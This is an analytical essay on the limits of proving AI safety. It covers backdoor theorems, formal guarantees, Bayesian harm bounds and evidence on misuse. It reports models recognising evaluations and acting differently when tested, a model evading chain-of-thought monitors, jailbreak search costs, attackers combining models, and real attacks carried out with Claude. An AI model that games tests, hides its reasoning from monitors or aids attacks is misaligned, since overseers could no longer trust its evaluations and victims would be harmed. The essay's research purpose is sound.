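The theorems about triggers, backdoors and filters show that bad models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. According to Srivastava, the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution, but not that this distribution arises in practice.

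Showing that a bad model can exist is enough to raise concern when someone has a reason to build it. A dishonest supplier has such a reason, so a bank should not accept query tests as proof that a model it buys has no backdoor. If the developer is honest, the question is whether training can produce a similar model by accident, and answering it requires evidence about real models.

Some of that evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among the card's main findings.

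Such a model has one element of Srivastava's theorem, because the condition "this is not a test" can be rare in tests and almost universal in use. If a model recognized every test, ε would be zero and no number of tests would reveal how it behaves in real use. If it mistook 1% of tests for real use, 300 random tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one that it mistook. More realistic tests could therefore help the bank far more than additional tests of the same kind.

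The other ingredient is worse behaviour when the model believes it is in use. Awareness alone doesn't establish that, because a model can recognize a test and still act as it would otherwise. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The bank therefore has to measure whether a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, rather than assume it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

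Real models also lack the perfect concealment of the models constructed for the theorems. Some write about being tested in the working text they produce before an answer (their chain of thought), which a monitor can read. This advantage may not last, since Mowshowitz's list also includes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

### Hardness assumptions are empirical

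The cryptographic theorems assume that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Srivastava notes that these assumptions remain unproven. The main evidence for a particular scheme's security is that capable people have tried and failed to break it, and that evidence can change quickly.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, is a recent example. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a NIST selection process and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens it, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

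According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, which halved HAWK's key strength. Halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme would cut the work of breaking it from about 10^38 steps to about 10^19. Anthropic said the attack did not affect any system in production.

The attack shows that two years of expert review can miss a serious weakness, but it does not refute the theorem on backdoors, which needs only one secure signature scheme to exist. The assumptions behind the time-lock puzzles used in the filter theorems have also changed. Ball and colleagues base their puzzles on the difficulty of a calculation related to RSA encryption. A large quantum computer could break these puzzles, and they point to newer ones based on a problem that may resist quantum attacks.

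If such an assumption failed completely, the impossibility theorem that depends on it would no longer apply, and auditors might find backdoors that had seemed undetectable. But the bank's payment messages might also become easier to forge, because the bank relies on the same kinds of assumption to protect them.

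## Proofs that depend on a model of the world

A bank can prove that its software never sends a payment above a set limit without approval, because the software controls what it sends. Customers care more about whether their money reaches the right supplier. Proving that requires premises about suppliers, other banks and the records the software relies on, because it depends on facts about the world outside the software.

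### Specifications and requirements

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, analysed this gap in 1997. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world. A specification describes what a machine must do, using only things it can observe or control. To get from the specification to the requirement, engineers have to add facts about how the world behaves:

specification + properties of the world ⇒ requirement

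Suppose the requirement is that every payment reaches the supplier who issued the invoice. The bank's software can't observe who owns an account, so its specification might be that every payment goes to the account listed in the supplier file. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if the file is correct. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change an entry, the software still meets its specification and the proof is still valid, but the money goes to the fraudster.

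*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a theorem about AI agents. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. With each request, it must supply a formal proof that agreed constraints will hold throughout the action. The Airlock carries out the request only after checking that the proof is correct.

In the main example, a family uses a travel agency's agent to book a trip. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. Later, an email tells it to send the passport to a different address. Both requests fail because no valid proof exists for either, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

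Each tool comes with a model that lists every state a call could lead to, including intermediate ones. The agent has to prove that all of these states satisfy the constraints. If a hotel may add fees to a €900 booking, the model must include the states with fees. The list can't be empty, or a call the model doesn't cover would pass automatically.

The Airlock applies the constraints to its records, so the theorem needs two premises that connect the records to the world. Fidelity means the records remain a valid description of the world while the contract runs. Adequacy means the world is safe if the records describe it and satisfy the constraints. The proof goes through the actions one at a time. The checked proofs ensure that the records satisfy the constraints, and fidelity ensures that they remain valid, so by adequacy the world is safe at every moment.

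Adequacy can sometimes be proved with arithmetic. If each booking is recorded at its highest possible cost and the recorded total can't exceed €2,000, actual spending can't exceed €2,000 either. Fidelity is harder to prove because it depends on outside services. A hotel may cancel a room after confirming it, which would make "the room is booked" false even though "the hotel confirmed on Monday" is still true.

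The constraints can also differ from what people want. In the travel contract, both sides choose an AI model in advance to rate the hotels, and its ratings count as correct under the contract. The theorem guarantees a recorded rating of at least 7, but the hotel could still be unpleasant.

If the agent can act only through the Airlock, the theorem holds for every agent, including a malicious one. The bank would therefore not need to assume anything about its agent's goals, though it would still need assumptions about payment services, suppliers and anyone else who can change the facts that the records describe.

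### What engineers leave unstated

Engineers who work on cars, drones and other computer-controlled machines (cyber-physical systems) have relied on such premises for decades. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers in this field and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Much like Zave and Jackson, they say that a guarantee about a model becomes a guarantee about the real machine only if the assumptions linking the two are true.

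About 54% of the labels given to assumptions concerned modelling, such as how the researchers represented the system and whether the model was accurate. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a missed obstacle can easily cause an accident. Papers that used neural networks seldom stated assumptions specific to those networks. Many safety guarantees held only if the machine started in a certain range of states.

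A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold, including any the paper leaves unstated. A proof that a car brakes in time for every obstacle it detects doesn't cover obstacles it fails to detect. When a paper states such an assumption, others can test it. For example, one paper in the review assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check in the sensor's logs.

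The review left out research on security and on interaction with people, so it provides little evidence about how often engineers make assumptions about attackers or operators.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using formal proofs to control the most capable AI systems. They argued that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof that they obey safety rules, and that the hardware should enforce this. They reasoned that even a superintelligent AI can't do something provably impossible.

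David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in 2024, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, it has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the world works and may be a probability distribution over several hypotheses
- a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable states of the world
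- a verifier, which checks whether an action or policy violates the specification

The resulting guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely. For the bank, the specification might be that no customer loses money to fraud. The world model would then have to describe how suppliers, fraudsters and other banks react to the agent's payments.

Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can build world models good enough for such proofs. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the result covered bugs in the software, not the landing itself. Critics argue that to predict whether an arbitrary new virus would harm people, we would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even an accurate model would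 need detailed data about the current state of the body, which nobody can collect. Someone would also have to confirm that a machine matches the design in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

Defenders reply that many useful properties are much narrower. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make the sequences of certain known pathogens doesn't require predicting illness. Other proposals include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a certain area or after a certain date.

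It seems that engineers could prove that a system meets a narrow specification, such as that a synthesizer never makes a sequence on a list. Whether the system meets the requirement behind that specification still depends on facts about the world. To conclude that nobody can use the synthesizer to obtain a dangerous virus, we also have to assume that the list is complete and that nobody can assemble the virus from harmless-looking pieces.

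Defenders also point out that the framework allows for probabilities. Critics answer that even a 1% chance of producing a pathogen would be far too high. But how low the probability must be depends on the harm. A proven error rate of 1 in 10,000 would be very useful to the bank for small payments that it can reverse.

Matching a proof to a machine is easier for software. In the travel example, both parties use remote attestation, in which a computer verifiably reports which program it is running. They can then check that the Airlock is the program they agreed on, but they have to trust the hardware that produces the report.

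### What the proofs of 2026 change

Critics expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but doubted that it would do much for the programme as a whole before superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. Finding proofs has since become much easier. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

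This matters for schemes like the Airlock, where the agent has to find a new proof for every action. Ciliberto and colleagues designed their scheme around the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should have little trouble proving that a hotel booking stays within a budget.

The accuracy of the world model is a separate problem. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century, and its truth doesn't depend on any measurement. A theorem about payments, by contrast, needs a formal description of banks, suppliers and their records. If that description is wrong, the proof can still be valid, and checking the proof won't reveal the error.

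AI can also help by drafting the description and checking it for mistakes. But somebody still has to compare the description with the world, and some of the necessary observations can't be made yet. For example, nobody can observe how fraudsters will react to the bank's agent before the bank starts using it.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

When it is unclear which world model is right, a system can keep many of them and act on the most cautious one that is still plausible. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this gives an upper limit on the probability of harm.

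The method is like a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous could be wrong. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate from any member, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that estimate. However, a large committee will usually include someone who predicts disaster from any action. The method therefore has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

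It works as follows:

1. Give each theory a prior weight, so that all the weights add up to 1. There can be infinitely many theories, as long as they can be put in a numbered list.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The results are the posterior weights.
3. Rank the theories by posterior weight. Keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the total weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
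4. For a proposed action, compute the probability of harm under each theory that remains, and take the highest. Reject the action if this number is above a chosen threshold.

Let π be the prior weight of the true theory. By the theorem, if α is less than δ × π, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the number in step 4 is never lower than the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

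The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z a probability p(z), and the weighted average over all the theories is m(z). Step 2 then multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected value of this factor is

Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

So W never rises on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. If a share price behaved like W but had a greater than 1/k chance of doing so, you could buy the share, sell it when the price had multiplied by k, and make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

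By Ville's inequality with k = 1/δ, there is at most a δ chance that the posterior weight of the true theory ever falls to δ × π. Otherwise the weight stays above δ × π, and therefore above α. The total weight in step 3 is never more than 1, so the true theory then always remains in the set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

The observations don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. If fraud changes over the year, the theorem still holds as long as the true theory describes how it changes.

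With i.i.d. data, a simpler rule eventually works. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior weight, the rule can select a different theory only if that theory predicts more harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed to reach that point.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and tries to get high rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The 1,024 possible reward rules have equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

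When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, which doesn't have this guarantee. So the guarantee made the agent much less useful, even in a game designed so that one of the theories was true.

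### If the true theory is missing

The harm bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 90% or 10% of the time. Each toss multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one theory or the other. After 100 tosses, tails is often ahead by about ten. The odds in favour of the 10% theory are then 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

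Suppose heads means harm. With α at 0.00005, the guardrail would now keep only the 10% theory and report a risk of 10%, while the true risk is 50%. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the weights never settle and which theory has the most weight keeps changing.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the more basic objection that confirming realizability requires showing that the list contains a theory that correctly models everything relevant to harm. In an open-ended setting, this amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

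The objection is strong but slightly overstates the circularity. We only have to know that the true theory is somewhere on the list, not which one it is, and the list can be very broad. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues allow causal models of any length, in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which they argue covers every known scientific model.

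A list that broad makes realizability plausible, but it weakens the harm bound. A common choice is to halve the prior weight for each extra bit in a theory's description. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior weight is about 10^−301, and a 95% guarantee requires an α of less than 10^−302. The guardrail would then have to account for many theories that fit the data very badly, some of which would probably predict disaster from harmless payments. A shorter list allows a larger α and a more useful guardrail, but it is less likely to include the true theory. To choose α, the developer needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight without knowing which theory is true.

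Even with the true theory on the list, the system can learn the wrong idea of harm. Suppose that under one theory, a payment is harmful if it was fraudulent, and under another, only if somebody reported the fraud. As long as people report every fraud, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can favour the right one. An unreported fraud is recorded as a harmless payment, which is evidence for the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues note that both theories are likely to stay in the set until the first false record. If the right theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt. That would help if an agent tried to hide its own frauds, but not if customers failed to notice a fraud.

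Computing the posterior weights exactly is also impractical for any realistic list of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but note that the agent might then learn to exploit the network's errors.

### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses part of this last problem, namely how likely training such a network is to produce a dangerous one.

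The proposed predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate established observations from things people have said. A message such as "ignore your instructions" goes into the data as a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because its training ignores the consequences of using its predictions. They specify what the data-labeling step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

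Write R for the largest share of dangerous predictors in any narrow band of training loss before training, and C for the most that training can multiply the share in any band. The bound is then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

In each band, the share before training is at most R, and training multiplies it by at most C, so the share after training is at most C × R. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed C × R either. The proof doesn't establish that C and R are small.

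Bengio and colleagues illustrate the case for a small R with a chatbot that gradually harms its users' mental health. To harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, then the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

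If the errors are not independent, R could be much larger. If 1% of predictors underestimate the danger of flattery, that one misconception might cause all 10,000 errors, and R would be close to 1%. Butler and Finelli made the same point about combining the failure rates of separate programs. The argument for a small R is therefore more convincing for harms that need many unrelated errors than for harms that could result from one widespread misconception.

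The argument also concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones. The bank can lose $5 million through a single wrong payment, which requires no coordination.

Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is too large, but finding none would not establish that R is small, because a sample of 1,000 predictors can't distinguish a share of one in a million from one in a trillion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

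Besides misuse, Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, which can differ from what would really happen. If nothing in the data points to a new type of fraud, even a perfect predictor will underestimate the risk, and it can still count as safe under the theorem. The guardrail can also approve 1,000 payments that each look acceptable but together create an unacceptable risk, so Bengio and colleagues need a separate assumption about the total risk.

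### Measuring the gap

The accuracy of a world model is easier to test for a robot in a room. Its controller works in a closed loop, repeatedly observing the robot's position and choosing the next command. Engineers usually design the controller with a simple mathematical model of the robot's movements. If they can measure the model's error, they can design the controller to tolerate errors of that size.

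Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this with a detailed simulator in place of the real world. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of sample states, so that every possible state is close to one of them.
2. For each sample state and each command, run the simulator many times and compare the average result with the model's prediction.
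3. Fit a function that is at least as large as all the measured differences. Add a margin for states between the samples and another for random error in the averages.
4. Design a controller that works for every error up to this size.

The margin between samples assumes that nearby states lead to similar results. The margin for random error assumes a limit on how much the simulator's results vary. The researchers estimate both quantities from data, so these premises are also measured.

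The method was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The simulator was run 1,000 times for each sample state and each of 441 combinations of speed and turning rate, which took almost nine hours. An earlier method had assumed that the same command in the same state always has the same result. The robot crashed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs with a controller based on that earlier method, and in none with the new controller. By the 3/n rule, this supports a crash rate below about 0.3% for the new controller from the tested starting position in that simulator.

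The formal guarantee is narrower than the test suggests. It covers only the robot's average path, which reaches the target and avoids the obstacles with 95.95% confidence. An average path can be safe even when the individual paths are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path goes down the middle.

According to the published figures, the robot can move at most 0.01 units per time step, but the gap for each position coordinate is about 0.112 units per step. No controller can correct errors 11 times as large as the robot's largest movement if the errors all go the wrong way, so at least one figure is probably wrong or uses a different scale. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 1,000 simulated runs are better evidence than the guarantee.

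Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on a real robot to future work. These measurements would be slower, because nobody can return a real robot to exactly the same state 1,000 times, and its wheels wear down. But the robot has only three state variables, two for its position and one for its direction, so engineers could collect enough data to find large errors in the simulator. They could also repeat the measurements after moving the robot to a new floor.

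The bank could test part of its own world model in the same way. It could compare the fees, delays and rejected payments that the model predicts with those in a sample of real payments, and add a margin for the differences. This would work much less well for fraud, because fraudsters can change their methods once they learn how the bank's agent works, whereas how slippery a floor is doesn't depend on the controller.

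## Adversaries: experiments and misuse records

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite email telling a customer that a supplier's bank account has changed. A real supplier that has switched banks might ask for the same email. A model's output depends only on its weights, its input and any random numbers, so the model has to treat the two requests alike. No theorem about the model can show that it helps only the honest supplier.

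### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the harm in most misuse depends on context the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The email is ordinary, and the harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse marketing emails too.

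They make the same argument about biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A model that refuses to state falsehoods would not stop disinformation either, because a propagandist can ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

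Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, since this burdens honest users much less than blocking all emails.

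Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket rule, arguing that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the setting.

A simple calculation helps to show where each side is right. Suppose a share q of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Let H be the extra harm that such a person can do with the answer, and B the benefit to an honest user. Refusing everyone is better on average if

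q × H > (1 − q) × B

If one in 1,000 requests for a business email comes from a fraudster, and the email is worth $1 to an honest user, refusing makes sense only if each answer to a fraudster adds more than $999 to the expected damage from fraud. That seems unlikely, since fraudsters can write emails themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works best for phishing, disinformation and other harms where the request is common and the harmful step happens outside the model. For child sexual abuse material, the benefit B is zero, so the model should always refuse.

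O'Keefe's position is more convincing for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. H could be so large that refusing is right even if only one sender in a million intends harm. But this argument applies only to requests that are specific enough. For a general question about growing cells, B is large and H is probably small.

These three quantities depend on who sends requests and what those people could do without the model, so they cannot be determined from the weights.

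Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that training a model to refuse deters casual attackers, but want the main defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. The bank's equivalent would be to phone the supplier on a number already on file before changing the supplier's account details, which works whether a person or a model wrote the email.

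Another option is to supply the missing context. An attacker can lie in a prompt, for example about their job, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or institution, as banks do with new customers. In the calculation, these checks sort users into groups with different values of q. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered the version without safeguards, Claude Mythos, only to trusted organizations, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

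In the same episode, the US government treated safety as a property of the model. Three days after the release, it restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions at the end of June, once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

### Safe models in combination

Even a model that refuses every harmful request can contribute to harm if the attacker also has another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), using 300 tasks that asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, succeeded on none. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, succeeded on about 3% at best. An attacker who used both succeeded on 43%.

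The attacker didn't have to get past the stronger model's safeguards. The theorems on filters concern harmful text that looks innocent, but the stronger model's output here really was innocent.

The gain depended on which models were paired. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, scored 24% alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while another rose only from 25% to 31%. The tasks were artificial and GPT-4 judged the results, but its errors would have to be very large to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The models are long out of date, and Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both the weak and the strong models improved.

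In differential privacy, the guarantees for separate releases combine into a weaker guarantee for all of them together, but there is no such rule for refusals. Even if the strong model never writes code with a deliberate flaw on any prompt, that guarantee does not limit what an attacker can achieve with two models. To get such a limit, a developer would have to consider every other model the attacker can reach, including those that other companies release later.

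### What it costs to break a model

Defences that passed fixed sets of tests have often failed once attackers adapted to them, so some researchers now measure how much effort it takes to break a model instead of asking whether anyone can.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this for four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined the parts automatically, and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak this way.

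Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain took only $58, and $24 was enough to find one for cyber attacks alone. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000 for each model.

Unlike the others, the last figure is a lower bound inferred from failed attempts. If each candidate jailbreak costs c dollars to test and a share p of them work, random search costs c/p dollars on average. When n candidates have all failed, p is below about 3/n by the 3/n rule, so the average cost is more than about cn/3. According to the technical report, also called *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested 1,000 random candidates. If these were independent draws, 1,000 failures would imply an average search of more than about 333 candidates. FAR.AI's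 own calculation also corrects for candidates that largely repeat one another.

Such a bound depends on how long the testers searched. If they had tried three times as many candidates without success, they could have reported a bound about three times as high for the same model. The $14,000 figure is a minimum, and the true price could be far higher.

But the minimum applies only to attackers who search at random. FAR.AI notes that its headline prices are based on a low-effort attacker, and that for some models, expert guidance led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also says the result does not certify safety.

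*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measures a model's resistance by how long testers take to break it. Testers at AISI broke every system they tried, but for some models the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were not much harder to break, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This suggests that developers have to work on safeguards separately from capability.

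An attacker can also choose which model to jailbreak. Raising the cost of jailbreaking the strongest model from $14,000 to $1 million makes no difference to someone who can do the same job by jailbreaking another model for $58. The increase helps only if the other model is too weak for the job, and it may not stay too weak for long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones.

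### Budgets, skills and aims

Whether $14,000 is a lot depends on the attacker. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit a crime when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost, including the chance and severity of punishment. A 1% chance of stealing $5 million from the bank is worth $50,000, so a $14,000 jailbreak would be a good investment for a fraudster who doesn't expect to be caught. Someone who steals $2,000 at a time would need more than seven successful thefts to make a profit. But a universal jailbreak can be reused, and its finder might sell it to others.

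Terrorist groups and intelligence services aren't mainly after money, so this comparison is of little use in predicting what they will do. Economists can estimate what fraud pays. Criminologists study who commits it, and whether people who fail at one target give up or move to another (moving is called displacement). FAR.AI assumes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several. This is plausible, but it is a claim about people, so tests of models can't confirm it.

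Security researchers can study attackers' skills, mainly by attacking systems themselves. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

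Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially if they have a version of the model without safeguards. They are much less confident about states, which have more money and specialists, and whose real abilities are classified. States may also be able to steal the weights, and then the testers lose their advantage. A threat model limited to ordinary fraudsters is therefore easier for the bank to defend than one that includes a hostile government, but the bank still has to explain why a hostile government would leave it alone.

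### What misuse reports record

Developers of closed models can see how people use their models, and some publish the cases of misuse they find. These reports provide evidence about real attackers that laboratory tests cannot.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November it reported a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

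For a threat model, the August case is evidence that a criminal will use an AI agent to attack many organizations for money. The November case is evidence that at least one state-backed group considered a commercial model worth using, although it presumably had other tools. That group gave the model small tasks that looked innocent, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would lead us to expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why investigators can do better than the model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request separately, and a completed attack is evidence of what the user intended.

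But the reports cover only the misuse that developers detected and chose to publish. If a developer reports banning 100 accounts for fraud, there could have been 200 such accounts, if its monitoring catches half of them, or 10,000, if it catches 1%. The report would look the same either way. A rise in reported misuse from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better monitoring.

A method biologists use to count fish in a lake could help here. Suppose outside investigators trace 50 frauds back to accounts with the developer, and the developer had already found ten of them. That suggests its monitoring catches about 20%, so its 100 banned accounts suggest a total of about 500. The method assumes that the two groups find accounts independently. If both mostly catch careless fraudsters, the true total is higher, perhaps much higher. The method would also require more cooperation between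 developers, police and banks than a published report does.

Developers have no record of some misuse, because people can run downloadable models on their own computers. Reports also omit anyone who gave up after a refusal, so they can't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented. Public databases don't fill these gaps. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which cover only the incidents that journalists hear about and find interesting. The essay also calls it striking how little is known about how attackers use AI.

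### Trials with novices

H in the calculation above is the extra harm someone can do with a model's help. Researchers can't measure it directly, but they can measure how much a model improves people's performance on related tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines this improvement, usually called uplift, as the increase in human capability that results from access to AI.

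Benchmarks of the model alone are a poor substitute for testing what people can do with it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026) notes that it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

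The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) achieved. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

Only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it, but they make a fivefold increase very unlikely for these models and users.

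The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without AI. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

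Novices using the models also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

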